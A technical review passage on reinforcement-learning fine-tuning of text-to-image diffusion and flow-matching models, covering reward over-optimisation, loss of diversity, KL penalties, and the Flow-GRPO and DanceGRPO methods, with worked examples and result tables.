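Zhang and colleagues retrained the rival methods on the same model and prompts, with ImageReward as the reward. Five raters judged each pair of images for 400 prompts. In the table below, RAFT repeatedly generates images with the latest model and trains on the best of them. The reward-weighted method comes from Lee and colleagues. Both scores are averages over DiffusionDB prompts held back from training.

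| Method | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score | Hours to converge | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – | – |
| Policy gradients | 0.845 | 5.918 | 12.1 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.438 | 5.821 | 33.8 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 8.4 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 6.9 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5.5 (diverged) | 5 |

The factor of 200 from the animal experiment has fallen to about 1.4. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method converged in 1,000 steps and DRaFT in 4,000, but each of their steps took longer, so DRaFT finished first.

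ReFL has by far the highest reward but ranks only fourth, and its images were crowded with detail and fine-grained noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods with direct access to the reward's gradient are more prone to reward hacking. This is plausible because the reward's gradient exposes every pixel change that would raise the score, including changes a person would never notice, while a policy gradient can reinforce only what the sampler produces.

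But their experiment doesn't establish this. The raters compared converged models, and ReFL had reached a much higher reward than any other method, so an earlier checkpoint might have done better. DRaFT is a closer comparison. Its ImageReward score was nearly the same as that of policy gradients, but it ranked lower and its aesthetic score fell below the original model's. However, apart from RAFT, which collapsed, DRaFT was also the only method whose worse images had an obvious likely cause. It was trained without the ordinary denoising training, and leaving that out had made the policy-gradient images grainy too.

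There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. With the same stochastic sampler and a full backward pass, the reward gradient and the policy gradient both estimate the gradient of the expected reward. Neither changes which images the reward favours. A difference in reward hacking would have to come from the speed of training, the shortened backward pass, or errors in the estimates.

Policy-gradient training also leads to reward hacking when it runs for long enough. Deng and colleagues trained a model with DDPO on the aesthetic score for 250 rounds, about 128,000 images, and it ended up producing much the same picture whether the prompt said cat, butterfly or frog. DRaFT collapsed to similar-looking images in much shorter runs on the same score. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that training with reward gradients exploits the scorer's errors sooner.

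### Smoothing the scorer

In 2026 Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, offered a different diagnosis. They compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a classifier badly wrong, and blame places where the reward changes steeply with small changes to the image. Their remedy replaces an image's score with the lowest score in its neighbourhood:

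r̃(x, c) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ, c)

Suppose one image scores 0.9 but a nearly identical one scores 0.3, while another image scores 0.8 and nothing close to it scores below 0.75. The smoothed reward ranks the second of these candidates, at 0.8, above the first, reversing the order given by the original reward. To approximate the smoothed reward's gradient, the method moves the image one small step in the direction that lowers the reward and computes the gradient at that point. It also shifts the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward. The scorer does not need retraining.

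When Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPS v2 with DRaFT, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence that sharpness lowers the scores, since sharpness and the scores could simply have changed as training went on. Adding smoothing provided stronger evidence. On the HPS v2 prompts, it raised AlignProp's PickScore from 20.2 to 21.5 and its ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53, though neither was the training reward. DRaFT-LV gained less, with PickScore rising from 20.7 to 20.9 and ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.19.

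Smoothing also raised AlignProp's score on the training reward, from 24.9 to 32.0. If smoothing only prevented hacking, that score should have stayed level or fallen, so smoothing probably also makes the reward easier to optimise. In a study with 17 people on two larger models, the smoothed versions won between 57 and 68 per cent of comparisons. The paper gives the ImageReward score of DRTune, another gradient method, after smoothing as 0.903 in the text but 1.452 in the table. Kim and Sim did not try smoothing with policy gradients, so their results cannot show whether reward gradients suffer more from sharpness than policy gradients do.

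Researchers still use reward gradients, and have applied smoothing to the baselines ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp and DRTune on models up to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. They have also kept developing losses based on preference pairs, which suit anyone who has a large set of human choices and doesn't want to generate images during training. Policy gradients remain the more general tool for rewards that are not differentiable, such as an exact object count, or that are computed over a whole set of images.

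## First measurements of over-optimisation and lost diversity

The comparisons of early 2024 covered only finished models, so they couldn't show whether ReFL's images had been better halfway through training. To find when a run should have stopped, researchers have to measure quality throughout the run with a measure that the run doesn't optimise, as language-model researchers were the first to do.

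### A peak in the true score

Paying people to judge every checkpoint is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the labels. They then trained a language model with PPO to maximise a small model's score and tracked the gold score.

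The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the score used in training kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the gold score set to zero at the start, its curve was close to

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance the model is back to its original quality, and beyond that it is worse than before training. Using a larger reward model left a almost unchanged but lowered b, which can matter a great deal. For example, if a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the best gold score from 1.8 to 3.1.

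Noise in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose the training score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is then expected to be only 1 point above the mean in true quality. Noise of this kind halves the gain but can't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its score no longer tracks quality. For images, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists high-contrast artefacts among the surface features that a model can exaggerate to raise its score.

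The experiment also tested the KL penalty, on which DDPO and DPOK disagreed. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early. The penalty raised the training score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO-style training of language models, measuring quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula is less certain than the peak in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out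 that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

An equivalent experiment for images could use a large scorer such as HPSv3 as the gold model and fine-tune generators on smaller scorers trained on its labels. The 2024 image studies described below measured parts of the curve instead. They tested scorers on a generator's own images, compared the training reward with a second scorer's ratings, and plotted reward against KL divergence.

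### Scorers tested on a generator's own images

In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v2.1 to generate 50 images for each of 550 prompts, without trying to fool any scorer. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and at least two of them accepted 42 per cent of the images. The table shows the fraction of comparisons in which each scorer gave a matching image a higher score than a non-matching one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 0.5.

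| Scorer | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Scorers trained on human preferences did better overall, but ImageReward still ranked about a third of the pairs for counting prompts in the wrong order. Such errors can lower image quality even without fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to pick the best of 16, 64 or 256 images, the chosen images looked worse as the pool grew.

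TextNorm, their remedy, compares an image's score for the requested prompt c with its scores for similar prompts c_i that mean something else:

r̃(x, c) = exp(r(x, c)/τ) / (exp(r(x, c)/τ) + Σ_i exp(r(x, c_i)/τ))

The constant τ controls how strongly differences between scores affect the reward. Suppose the prompt is "two dogs" and the only contrasting prompt is "three dogs". Image A scores 1.0 for two dogs and 0.9 for three, while image B scores 0.8 and 0.2. A has the higher original reward. With τ = 0.2, A gets 0.62 and B gets 0.95, because B's score depends much more on the number of dogs.

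The version of TextNorm in the table also combines ImageReward with PickScore, which accounts for most of the gain. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone reached 0.764. Contrasting prompts written by a language model raised this to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Random contrasting prompts lowered it to 0.641. Kim and colleagues also tuned TextNorm's settings lightly on this benchmark, so its lead may be somewhat inflated.

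Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 with each reward and had three annotators compare 60 sets of images. With reward-weighted training, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt match as its rivals, with similar image quality. With DDPO, the gain in prompt match was larger but image quality fell. They suspect this happened because the annotators who labelled their tuning data had mostly judged prompt match. TextNorm's formula may also be a cause, because it removes any reward for general attractiveness. If a scorer adds the same bonus to an attractive image whatever the prompt, the bonus cancels out of the fraction.

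This study showed that a better scorer improves prompt match, but it didn't track how quality changed during training. Kim and colleagues used the reward to pick each checkpoint, choosing the earliest one at which the most images outscored the original model's. A poor scorer could therefore harm both the training and the choice of when to stop.

### Judging with a different scorer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, came closer to the language-model curve. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one scorer and plotted a second scorer's rating against the training reward. The second scorer was ImageReward for models trained on the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore for those trained on HPS v2, and HPS v2 for those trained on PickScore.

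They suspected that over-optimisation arises partly because methods such as DDPO score only the finished image, although the model builds it step by step. In the terms of reinforcement learning, this conflicts with the model's inductive bias, the assumptions built into how it works. Their method, TDPO, gives each step its own reward:

T(x_t, c) = r(x_0, c) − V(x_t, c)

V is the output of a critic, a small network trained to predict the final reward from the partly denoised image. If the critic predicts 6.0 at some step and the finished image scores 6.5, the step's reward is 0.5. T is therefore an advantage with a learned baseline, similar to the one DPOK used for large prompt sets, rather than a separate judgement of the unfinished image.

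TDPO also updates the model after each denoising step, making 100 updates per round where the standard DDPO program makes two. When Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 100 updates per round, it learned faster but over-optimised more. At the same training reward, the second scorer rated TDPO's images higher than those of DDPO or AlignProp, including for animals not used in training. The comparison with the faster DDPO suggests that TDPO's critic helped, since frequent updates alone increased over-optimisation.

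Zhang and colleagues also looked for primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit to its earliest training data. They sorted the critic's neurons into active ones, which responded to the data, and dormant ones, which did not, then periodically reset some or all of them to random starting values. Resetting active neurons reduced over-optimisation, and it preserved the second scorer's ratings better than a KL penalty did. Resetting dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse, and resetting all neurons was also harmful, though less so. They conclude that active neurons carry the primacy bias and dormant ones limit overfitting. A simpler explanation is that a critic with fewer working neurons overfits less. One could test this by training a smaller critic from the start.

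Zhang and colleagues count both a fall and a slow rise in the second score as signs of over-optimisation. According to Gao and colleagues' analysis, noise alone could cause a slow rise, and the images may still be improving. A second scorer can also share the first one's errors. PickScore and HPS v2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so a rise in both could come from a shared flaw. ImageReward and the LAION predictor have less in common, but ImageReward also takes the prompt into account, so its score can fall when images drift from the prompt, even if they look better. People would still have to judge images from several points in the run to find when quality peaked.

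### Why even a perfect reward reduces variety

Even a perfect reward can make a model's images less varied. Moving probability from an image that scores 0.8 to one that scores 0.9 always raises the expected reward, Σ_x p(x)·r(x). If a single image scores highest, the distribution that maximises expected reward produces only that image. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove this for a model that can represent any distribution and call it the inevitability of reward hacking.

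Clark and colleagues saw DRaFT's images become alike and blamed flaws in the reward. Among other fixes, they tried heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the scorer during training. Jena and colleagues point out that this only creates a different reward with its own best image. Calling every such collapse reward hacking confuses two separate problems. A better scorer can keep garish images from scoring highest, but the unpenalised objective still wouldn't favour variety.

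The KL penalty favours variety, and a larger weight β preserves more of it. If the reference model produces four images equally often, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the best image's share under the optimal distribution from the first section is 29 per cent at β = 1, 64 per cent at β = 0.1, and 99 per cent at β = 0.02. The effective number of images, the exponential of the distribution's entropy, falls from 3.98 to 2.58 and then to 1.04.

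Even when the optimal model produces varied images, the penalty may do little to stop a model from collapsing. If the reference model makes n equally good images equally often, the optimal model keeps them all, but producing just one of them lowers the objective by only β·log n. For a thousand images and β = 0.01, the loss is 0.07 reward points, which a scorer would offset by overrating one of the images by 0.1.

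The shape of the reward also affects how much variety is lost. Let z be a feature of the image, such as brightness, that follows a Gaussian with variance s² in the reference model's output. If the reward rises linearly with z, the optimum shifts towards brighter images but the variance stays at s². If the reward instead peaks at a preferred brightness m, as in r = −k(z − m)²/2, the variance shrinks to s²/(1 + k·s²/β). A measure of variety should therefore distinguish a change in the average image from a loss of spread.

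### Counting different images

The simplest way to measure diversity is to generate several images for one prompt, turn each into a feature vector with a network such as CLIP, and average the distance between every pair. With the cosine distance, two images whose feature vectors point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. It starts from a table K of similarities between the n images, with 1 for each image compared with itself, and takes the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n:

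Vendi = exp(−Σ_i λ_i·log λ_i)

The score ranges from 1 for n identical images to n for n completely dissimilar images. Two images with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38.

Other measures compare the fine-tuned model's images with the original model's. FID does this, but it also penalises a change in the average image, which may be the goal of training. Recall measures how much of the original model's range the new model still covers. Jena and colleagues added a spectral distance, the sum of squared differences between the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices of the two sets' image features. Because these eigenvalues describe only spread, shifting or rotating a whole set of features doesn't change them.

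All these measures can count undesirable differences as useful variety. Random noise can make images less alike, and a measure that uses the original model as the ideal also rewards keeping that model's mistakes.

### Trading reward for variety

Jena and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT on PickScore and HPS v2. After PickScore training, SDXL's pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn had nearly the same pose and background from every starting noise. To measure the loss of diversity, they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with images from the original model.

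They tried eight KL weights from 0.1 to 50, each requiring a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL gave good images at a KL weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. They also tested LoRA scaling, a method from the DRaFT paper that multiplies the trained correction to the model's weights by a number between 0 and 1 and requires no retraining.

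Their own method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), mixes the two models' estimates during sampling:

ε̃ = γ(t)·ε_ref(x_t, t, c) + (1 − γ(t))·ε_θ(x_t, t, c)

The weight γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so the original model sets the composition and the fine-tuned model fills in the details. In the paper's plots, AIG gave the best combinations of reward and variety on every measure. LoRA scaling came close on FID but had lower recall. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred AIG to plain DRaFT for both variety and quality, with no loss in prompt match.

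The results are less convincing evidence against KL penalties. The user study compared AIG only with DRaFT without a penalty. The KL runs apparently computed the penalty's gradient only at the last denoising step, as DRaFT did for the reward. But Jena and colleagues argue that the early steps determine how varied the images are, so a penalty on every step might have preserved more variety.

Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, also tried to protect the composition, but during training. Their hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF) takes a finished image, adds noise back up to a chosen step, and denoises it several times from there. DDPO then trains only on the steps from that point on. A variant, HRF-D, chooses the starting step automatically, balancing the gain in reward against the change in the image.

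They tested both on a model that generates faces without prompts, and calculated each score from 2,142 images. The Vendi scores in the table use CLIP features, and each belongs to the model in the row above it.

| Measure | Original | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| Vendi score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| File size, trained for small files | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
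| Vendi score | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |
| File size, trained for large files | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
| Vendi score | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |

Training with DDPO on the aesthetic score cut the effective number of faces by more than half. HRF kept nearly all of them but achieved only 16 per cent of DDPO's gain in reward. If DDPO's variety fell in proportion to its gain, its Vendi score at the same reward would have been about 9.4, not far below HRF's 9.89. HRF-D looks better, with 68 per cent of the gain and a Vendi score of 9.59, compared with an estimated 6.4 for DDPO at that reward. However, HRF-D used a learning rate 30 times higher in this task, so the method of choosing steps may not be the only reason for the better result. The scores for small files also show that training on a reward can increase measured variety, so Barceló and colleagues treat the diversity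 scores closest to the original model's as best, rather than the highest.

Better policy-gradient estimates may also help. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO with LOOP, which generates several images per prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each image's baseline. With the aesthetic reward, PPO had the lowest average distance between images on all four animal prompts tested. LOOP with four images per prompt reached the highest reward and kept more variety than PPO. The test was small, but it suggests that training can reach higher reward without losing as much variety.

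### Variety in flow-matching models

A flow-matching model with a deterministic sampler loses variety when fine-tuning makes it produce similar images from different starting noises. When McAllister and colleagues tested a KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they found that the trade-off between reward and variety appears in these models too.

Some newer training methods have no KL penalty towards the original model. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao et al., 2026) classifies Flow-GRPO as keeping the penalty and DiffusionNFT, which trains on re-noised images, as omitting it. It also distinguishes methods by the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. Suppose the target distribution produces two images equally often, but the model produces only one of them. The reverse divergence KL(p‖p*), which the objective in the first section minimises, is 0.69. The forward divergence KL(p*‖p) is infinite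 because the model never produces the other image.

FlowCPO minimises an upper bound on a forward divergence, using fixed sets of preferred and rejected images. When trained on preference pairs generated by the original model, it scored 0.84 on GenEval and 0.87 on text rendering, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for a flow-matching version of DPO. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the forward divergence preserved more variety.

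An alternative is to add a measure of variety to the reward. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), which examines rectified-flow models, explains how a sampler can exploit this sum. If one unit of variety is worth half a unit of total reward, replacing a good image with a bad but unusual one can raise the combined score. In a simple two-dimensional test averaged over 200 runs, the existing method with the highest reward had the least variety, and the one with the most variety had the lowest reward. The test also required a reward of at least 0.5 for every image, so that variety could not make up for an unacceptable one.

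## Policy gradients for flow-matching models, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, 2025

By 2025 many of the strongest open image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, were flow-matching models. DDPO could not train them without modification because their usual sampler, which follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), is deterministic, so no step has a probability for a policy gradient to adjust.

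*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) got around this by adding noise to the sampler in a way that leaves the distribution of images unchanged. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same conversion at about the same time. In principle, one could keep the deterministic sampler and compute densities by tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes the space around each trajectory, but Liu and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation. It would also limit exploration, which is necessary for reinforcement learning, because a deterministic sampler produces only one image from each starting noise.

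### Turning the ODE into a stochastic equation

Adding noise at every step would, on its own, leave the finished images noisy. The sampler corrects for this by also pushing the image slightly towards regions where noisy images are more common.

Let s = 1 − t measure progress from noise to image. The deterministic sampler moves each point by dx = −v·ds, and the density p of all the points then changes as

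∂p/∂s = ∇·(v·p)

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds random motion, dx = b·ds + σ·dw, where dw is a tiny Gaussian disturbance, σ sets its size and b is the drift still to be found. Its density follows the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂p/∂s = −∇·(b·p) + (σ²/2)·∇²p

Because ∇p = p·∇log p, the last term equals (σ²/2)·∇·(p·∇log p). The two densities therefore change in the same way if

b = −v + (σ²/2)·∇log p

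The new quantity, ∇log p, points in the direction in which noisy images become more common. A flow-matching network already supplies it. Given the clean image x_0, the point x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1 has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation t, and the gradient of its log density is −x_1/t. Averaging over every image and noise that could have produced x_t gives −E[x_1 | x_t]/t. And since x_t + (1 − t)·(x_1 − x_0) = x_1, the average noise is x_t + (1 − t)·v. So

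∇log p_t(x_t) = −(x_t + (1 − t)·v)/t

Putting this into the drift and taking a step of size Δ gives the update rule:

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·[v_θ + (σ_t²/(2t))·(x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ)] + σ_t·√Δ·z

The extra term in the square brackets removes a little of the noise that the network estimates is in x_t, and the last term adds fresh noise z in its place. The network needs no retraining before reinforcement learning starts, whereas an earlier speech-synthesis method required retraining it to predict a mean and a variance for the velocity.

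### The noise schedule and the KL penalty

Flow-GRPO uses the noise schedule

σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t))

with a = 0.7. There is a lot of noise early in sampling and almost none at the end. At t = 1 the formula is infinite, so a program has to cap it there. The schedule has the same shape as the one Adjoint Matching requires to remove the influence of the starting noise, but a²·t/(1 − t) is only about a quarter of that method's variance, 2t/(1 − t).

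Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian, as in DDPO. Write μ_θ for everything in the update rule except the last term. Then

log p_θ(x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−Δ} − μ_θ‖²/(2σ_t²·Δ) + constant

and the KL divergence from the reference model at that step is

KL_t = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ_t²·Δ) = (Δ/2)·(σ_t·(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)²·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

With Flow-GRPO's schedule this simplifies to

KL_t = (Δ/2)·(1/a + a/2)²·((1 − t)/t)·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

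So the penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. This leaves the model fairly free to change an image's composition, which it determines early, but keeps it much closer to the original model when it generates the final details.

The random and deterministic samplers match exactly only if the steps are infinitely small and the network predicts the velocity perfectly. Fine-tuning weakens the match further, because the formula for ∇log p assumes that v is the true average velocity for the images the model produces, and training on a reward doesn't preserve this. Developers train with the random sampler and then generate images with the deterministic one, so they have to test whether the improvement carries over.

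### Scoring a group

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning in language models in 2024. For a group of G images made from the same prompt, the advantage of image i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four images score 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every step that produced the first image more probable and every step that produced the last one less probable. Only the KL penalty affects the steps that produced the two middle images.

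Flow-GRPO then maximises

J(θ) = E[(1/G)·Σ_i (1/T)·Σ_t (min(ρ_{i,t}·A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·KL_{i,t})]

where T is the number of steps, ρ_{i,t} is the importance ratio of step t for image i, and ε sets the clipping range.

The released code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not the group's own as in the paper's formula. If the batch's deviation is 0.25, the four advantages become 2, 0, 0 and −2. The difference matters most when a group's rewards are nearly tied, because dividing by the group's own deviation then magnifies noise in the scorer. For scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the highest and lowest advantages are again ±1.41 with the group's own deviation, but only ±0.04 with a batch deviation of 0.25.

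### Ten steps in training, forty in use

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally takes 40 steps to make an image. Liu and colleagues trained it on images made in 10 steps and evaluated it at 40. On all three of their tasks, the model reached the same reward more than four times as fast as it did when trained on 40-step images. Training with five steps was not consistently faster still, and sometimes slowed learning.

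The ten-step images have shifted colours and blurred details, whereas images from 40 random steps look the same as those from 40 deterministic steps. Liu and colleagues explain that GRPO needs only the ranking within a group. If ten-step sampling degrades all 24 images for a prompt about equally, the one with the right number of giraffes still scores highest. This argument is more convincing for counting objects than for a reward that depends on fine texture, although ten-step sampling worked for PickScore too.

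An example in which each image is a single number shows where some of the damage comes from. If every clean image is 0, x_t should have a standard deviation of exactly t. A deterministic step of 0.1 from t = 0.5 gives the correct standard deviation of 0.4. A random step of the same size gives 0.415, because it adds slightly more noise than it removes. A random step of 0.025 gives 0.476, where 0.475 would be correct. Random runs with few steps therefore leave excess noise in the image, and the reward model has to score images unlike those it was trained on.

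Flow-CPS, another method from 2025, corrects this. Its initials stand for coefficients-preserving sampling. At each step it splits x_t into the network's estimates of the clean image, x̂_0 = x_t − t·v, and of the noise, x̂_1 = x_t + (1 − t)·v, and recombines them:

x_{t−Δ} = (1 − t + Δ)·x̂_0 + √((t − Δ)² − s²)·x̂_1 + s·z

where s is now the amount of fresh noise. The squares of the two noise coefficients always add up to (t − Δ)², the amount that the schedule prescribes at that point. In the example the spread comes out at exactly 0.4 for any permitted s. Evidence that the sampler matters comes from McAllister and colleagues, who replaced only Flow-GRPO's random sampler with one of their own and saw a large gain in prompt-following. Their sampler is a different one, so the result supports the diagnosis but doesn't measure how well Flow-CPS works.

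### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues trained low-rank corrections to the model's weights on 24 A800 graphics processors, with 24 images per prompt at 512 × 512 resolution. They ran a separate experiment for each of three rewards, which came from GenEval's object checks, text-reading software and PickScore.

The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, above the 0.84 that the Flow-GRPO paper lists for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 24 to 99 per cent on object positions, from 50 to 95 on counts, and from 52 to 86 on matching colours to objects. The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, with extra weight on the types of prompt that the model did poorly on, and the reward was a partial-credit version of the test. The comparison with GPT-4o is therefore uneven, because GPT-4o wasn't trained for this test, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows.

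They also tested whether the skill extended beyond the training prompts. One model trained on 60 classes of object scored 0.90 on 20 classes it had not trained on, compared with 0.64 for the original model. Another, trained to draw two to four objects, drew five or six correctly 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent before training. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate test of prompts with several objects, the score for two-dimensional layout rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for numbers rose from 0.593 to 0.675, though texture slipped from 0.734 to 0.724. The model learned something general about counting and placement, but it was less reliable outside the range it was trained on.

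For text rendering, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each asking for a sign with particular words. Accuracy rose from 59 to 92 per cent. In the third experiment, PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. If that difference is read as log-odds, people would be predicted to prefer the new images 83 per cent of the time.

The runs with and without a KL penalty are relevant to the disagreement between DDPO and DPOK. The table gives the score on each task, then three measures of general quality on DrawBench prompts. DeQA is a vision-language model that rates visible distortions.

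| Training run | Task score | LAION aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

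The GenEval runs allow a comparison at equal reward, which the DDPO and DPOK papers lacked. The runs with and without the penalty both end at 0.95, but the images are far worse without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found for language models. Training with the penalty takes longer. However, 0.95 is close to the ceiling, so the run without a penalty may have reached that score early and then kept drifting with little left to gain. In that case, stopping it at the right moment would have preserved some of the image quality.

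The PickScore runs with and without the penalty look almost the same in the table, probably because PickScore and the quality measures reward similar things. But without the penalty, the model converged on one style and made nearly identical pictures from different starting noises. None of the measures in the table can detect this, because they score one image at a time.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with reward-weighted training, fine-tuning on the best image of each group, and a form of DPO that paired the best and worst images. They tested these three methods both with fixed data and with a data-generating model refreshed every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO beat them all. DPO with refreshed data came second, and reward-weighted training didn't improve over time, as Black and colleagues had found with diffusion models.

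### DanceGRPO's choices

Xue and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, wanted one algorithm for diffusion and flow-matching models that handled images and video. They use the same group advantages and clipped objective as Flow-GRPO, but their training procedure differs in several ways.

- All images for a prompt start from the same noise. Differences in reward within a group then come only from the random steps, which the model can adjust. With separate starting noises, video training became unstable and led to reward hacking.
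- Each update uses a random 60 per cent of the steps in a trajectory, which saves computation.
- When there are several rewards, the program turns each into an advantage separately and adds the advantages. Adding raw scores would give more influence to whichever scorer has the wider range.
- There is no KL penalty by default, because leaving it out made little difference in their tests.
- The noise level is a constant 0.3. Lower values slowed learning a lot, and higher ones sometimes left the trained model producing noisy images.

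Guidance also made training less stable, so Xue and colleagues turned it off for FLUX.1-dev, which makes good images without it. Stable Diffusion needs guidance, so they trained its conditional and unconditional estimates together and made only one update per batch. Training both estimates doubled memory use.

Training Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DanceGRPO on the HPS v2.1 reward raised its HPS v2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.357 for ReFL, 0.297 for DDPO and 0.241 for an online version of DPO. All these runs used more than 10,000 prompts. When Xue and colleagues applied DDPO's objective to the random sampler for flow-matching models, training always diverged. They list prompt-level groups as one of the differences between DanceGRPO and DDPO, which fits with DDPO's earlier trouble on large prompt sets.

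The choice of reward strongly affected the results on FLUX.1-dev. Training on HPS v2.1 alone raised the HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372, but it lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561 and gave the images an unnatural, oily look. Adding CLIP similarity as a second reward produced a lower HPS score of 0.343 but the best GenEval score, 0.687. With HPS alone, Stable Diffusion v1.4 improved on GenEval, from 0.421 to 0.521, perhaps because the weaker model had so much room to improve at following prompts that even an imperfect reward helped.

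Human artists preferred the trained FLUX.1-dev on 240 prompts. The motion score of HunyuanVideo, an open text-to-video model, rose from 1.37 to 3.85 on the scorer used for training.

The two papers disagree about the KL penalty, but their results are compatible. DanceGRPO trained mainly on preference scores, and Flow-GRPO's quality measures also hardly changed when it trained on that kind of reward without a penalty. Variety fell instead, and Xue and colleagues' pictures show that different starting noises tend to give similar images after training. Their second reward partly served the purpose of Flow-GRPO's penalty by keeping the model from drifting towards images that HPS overrates.

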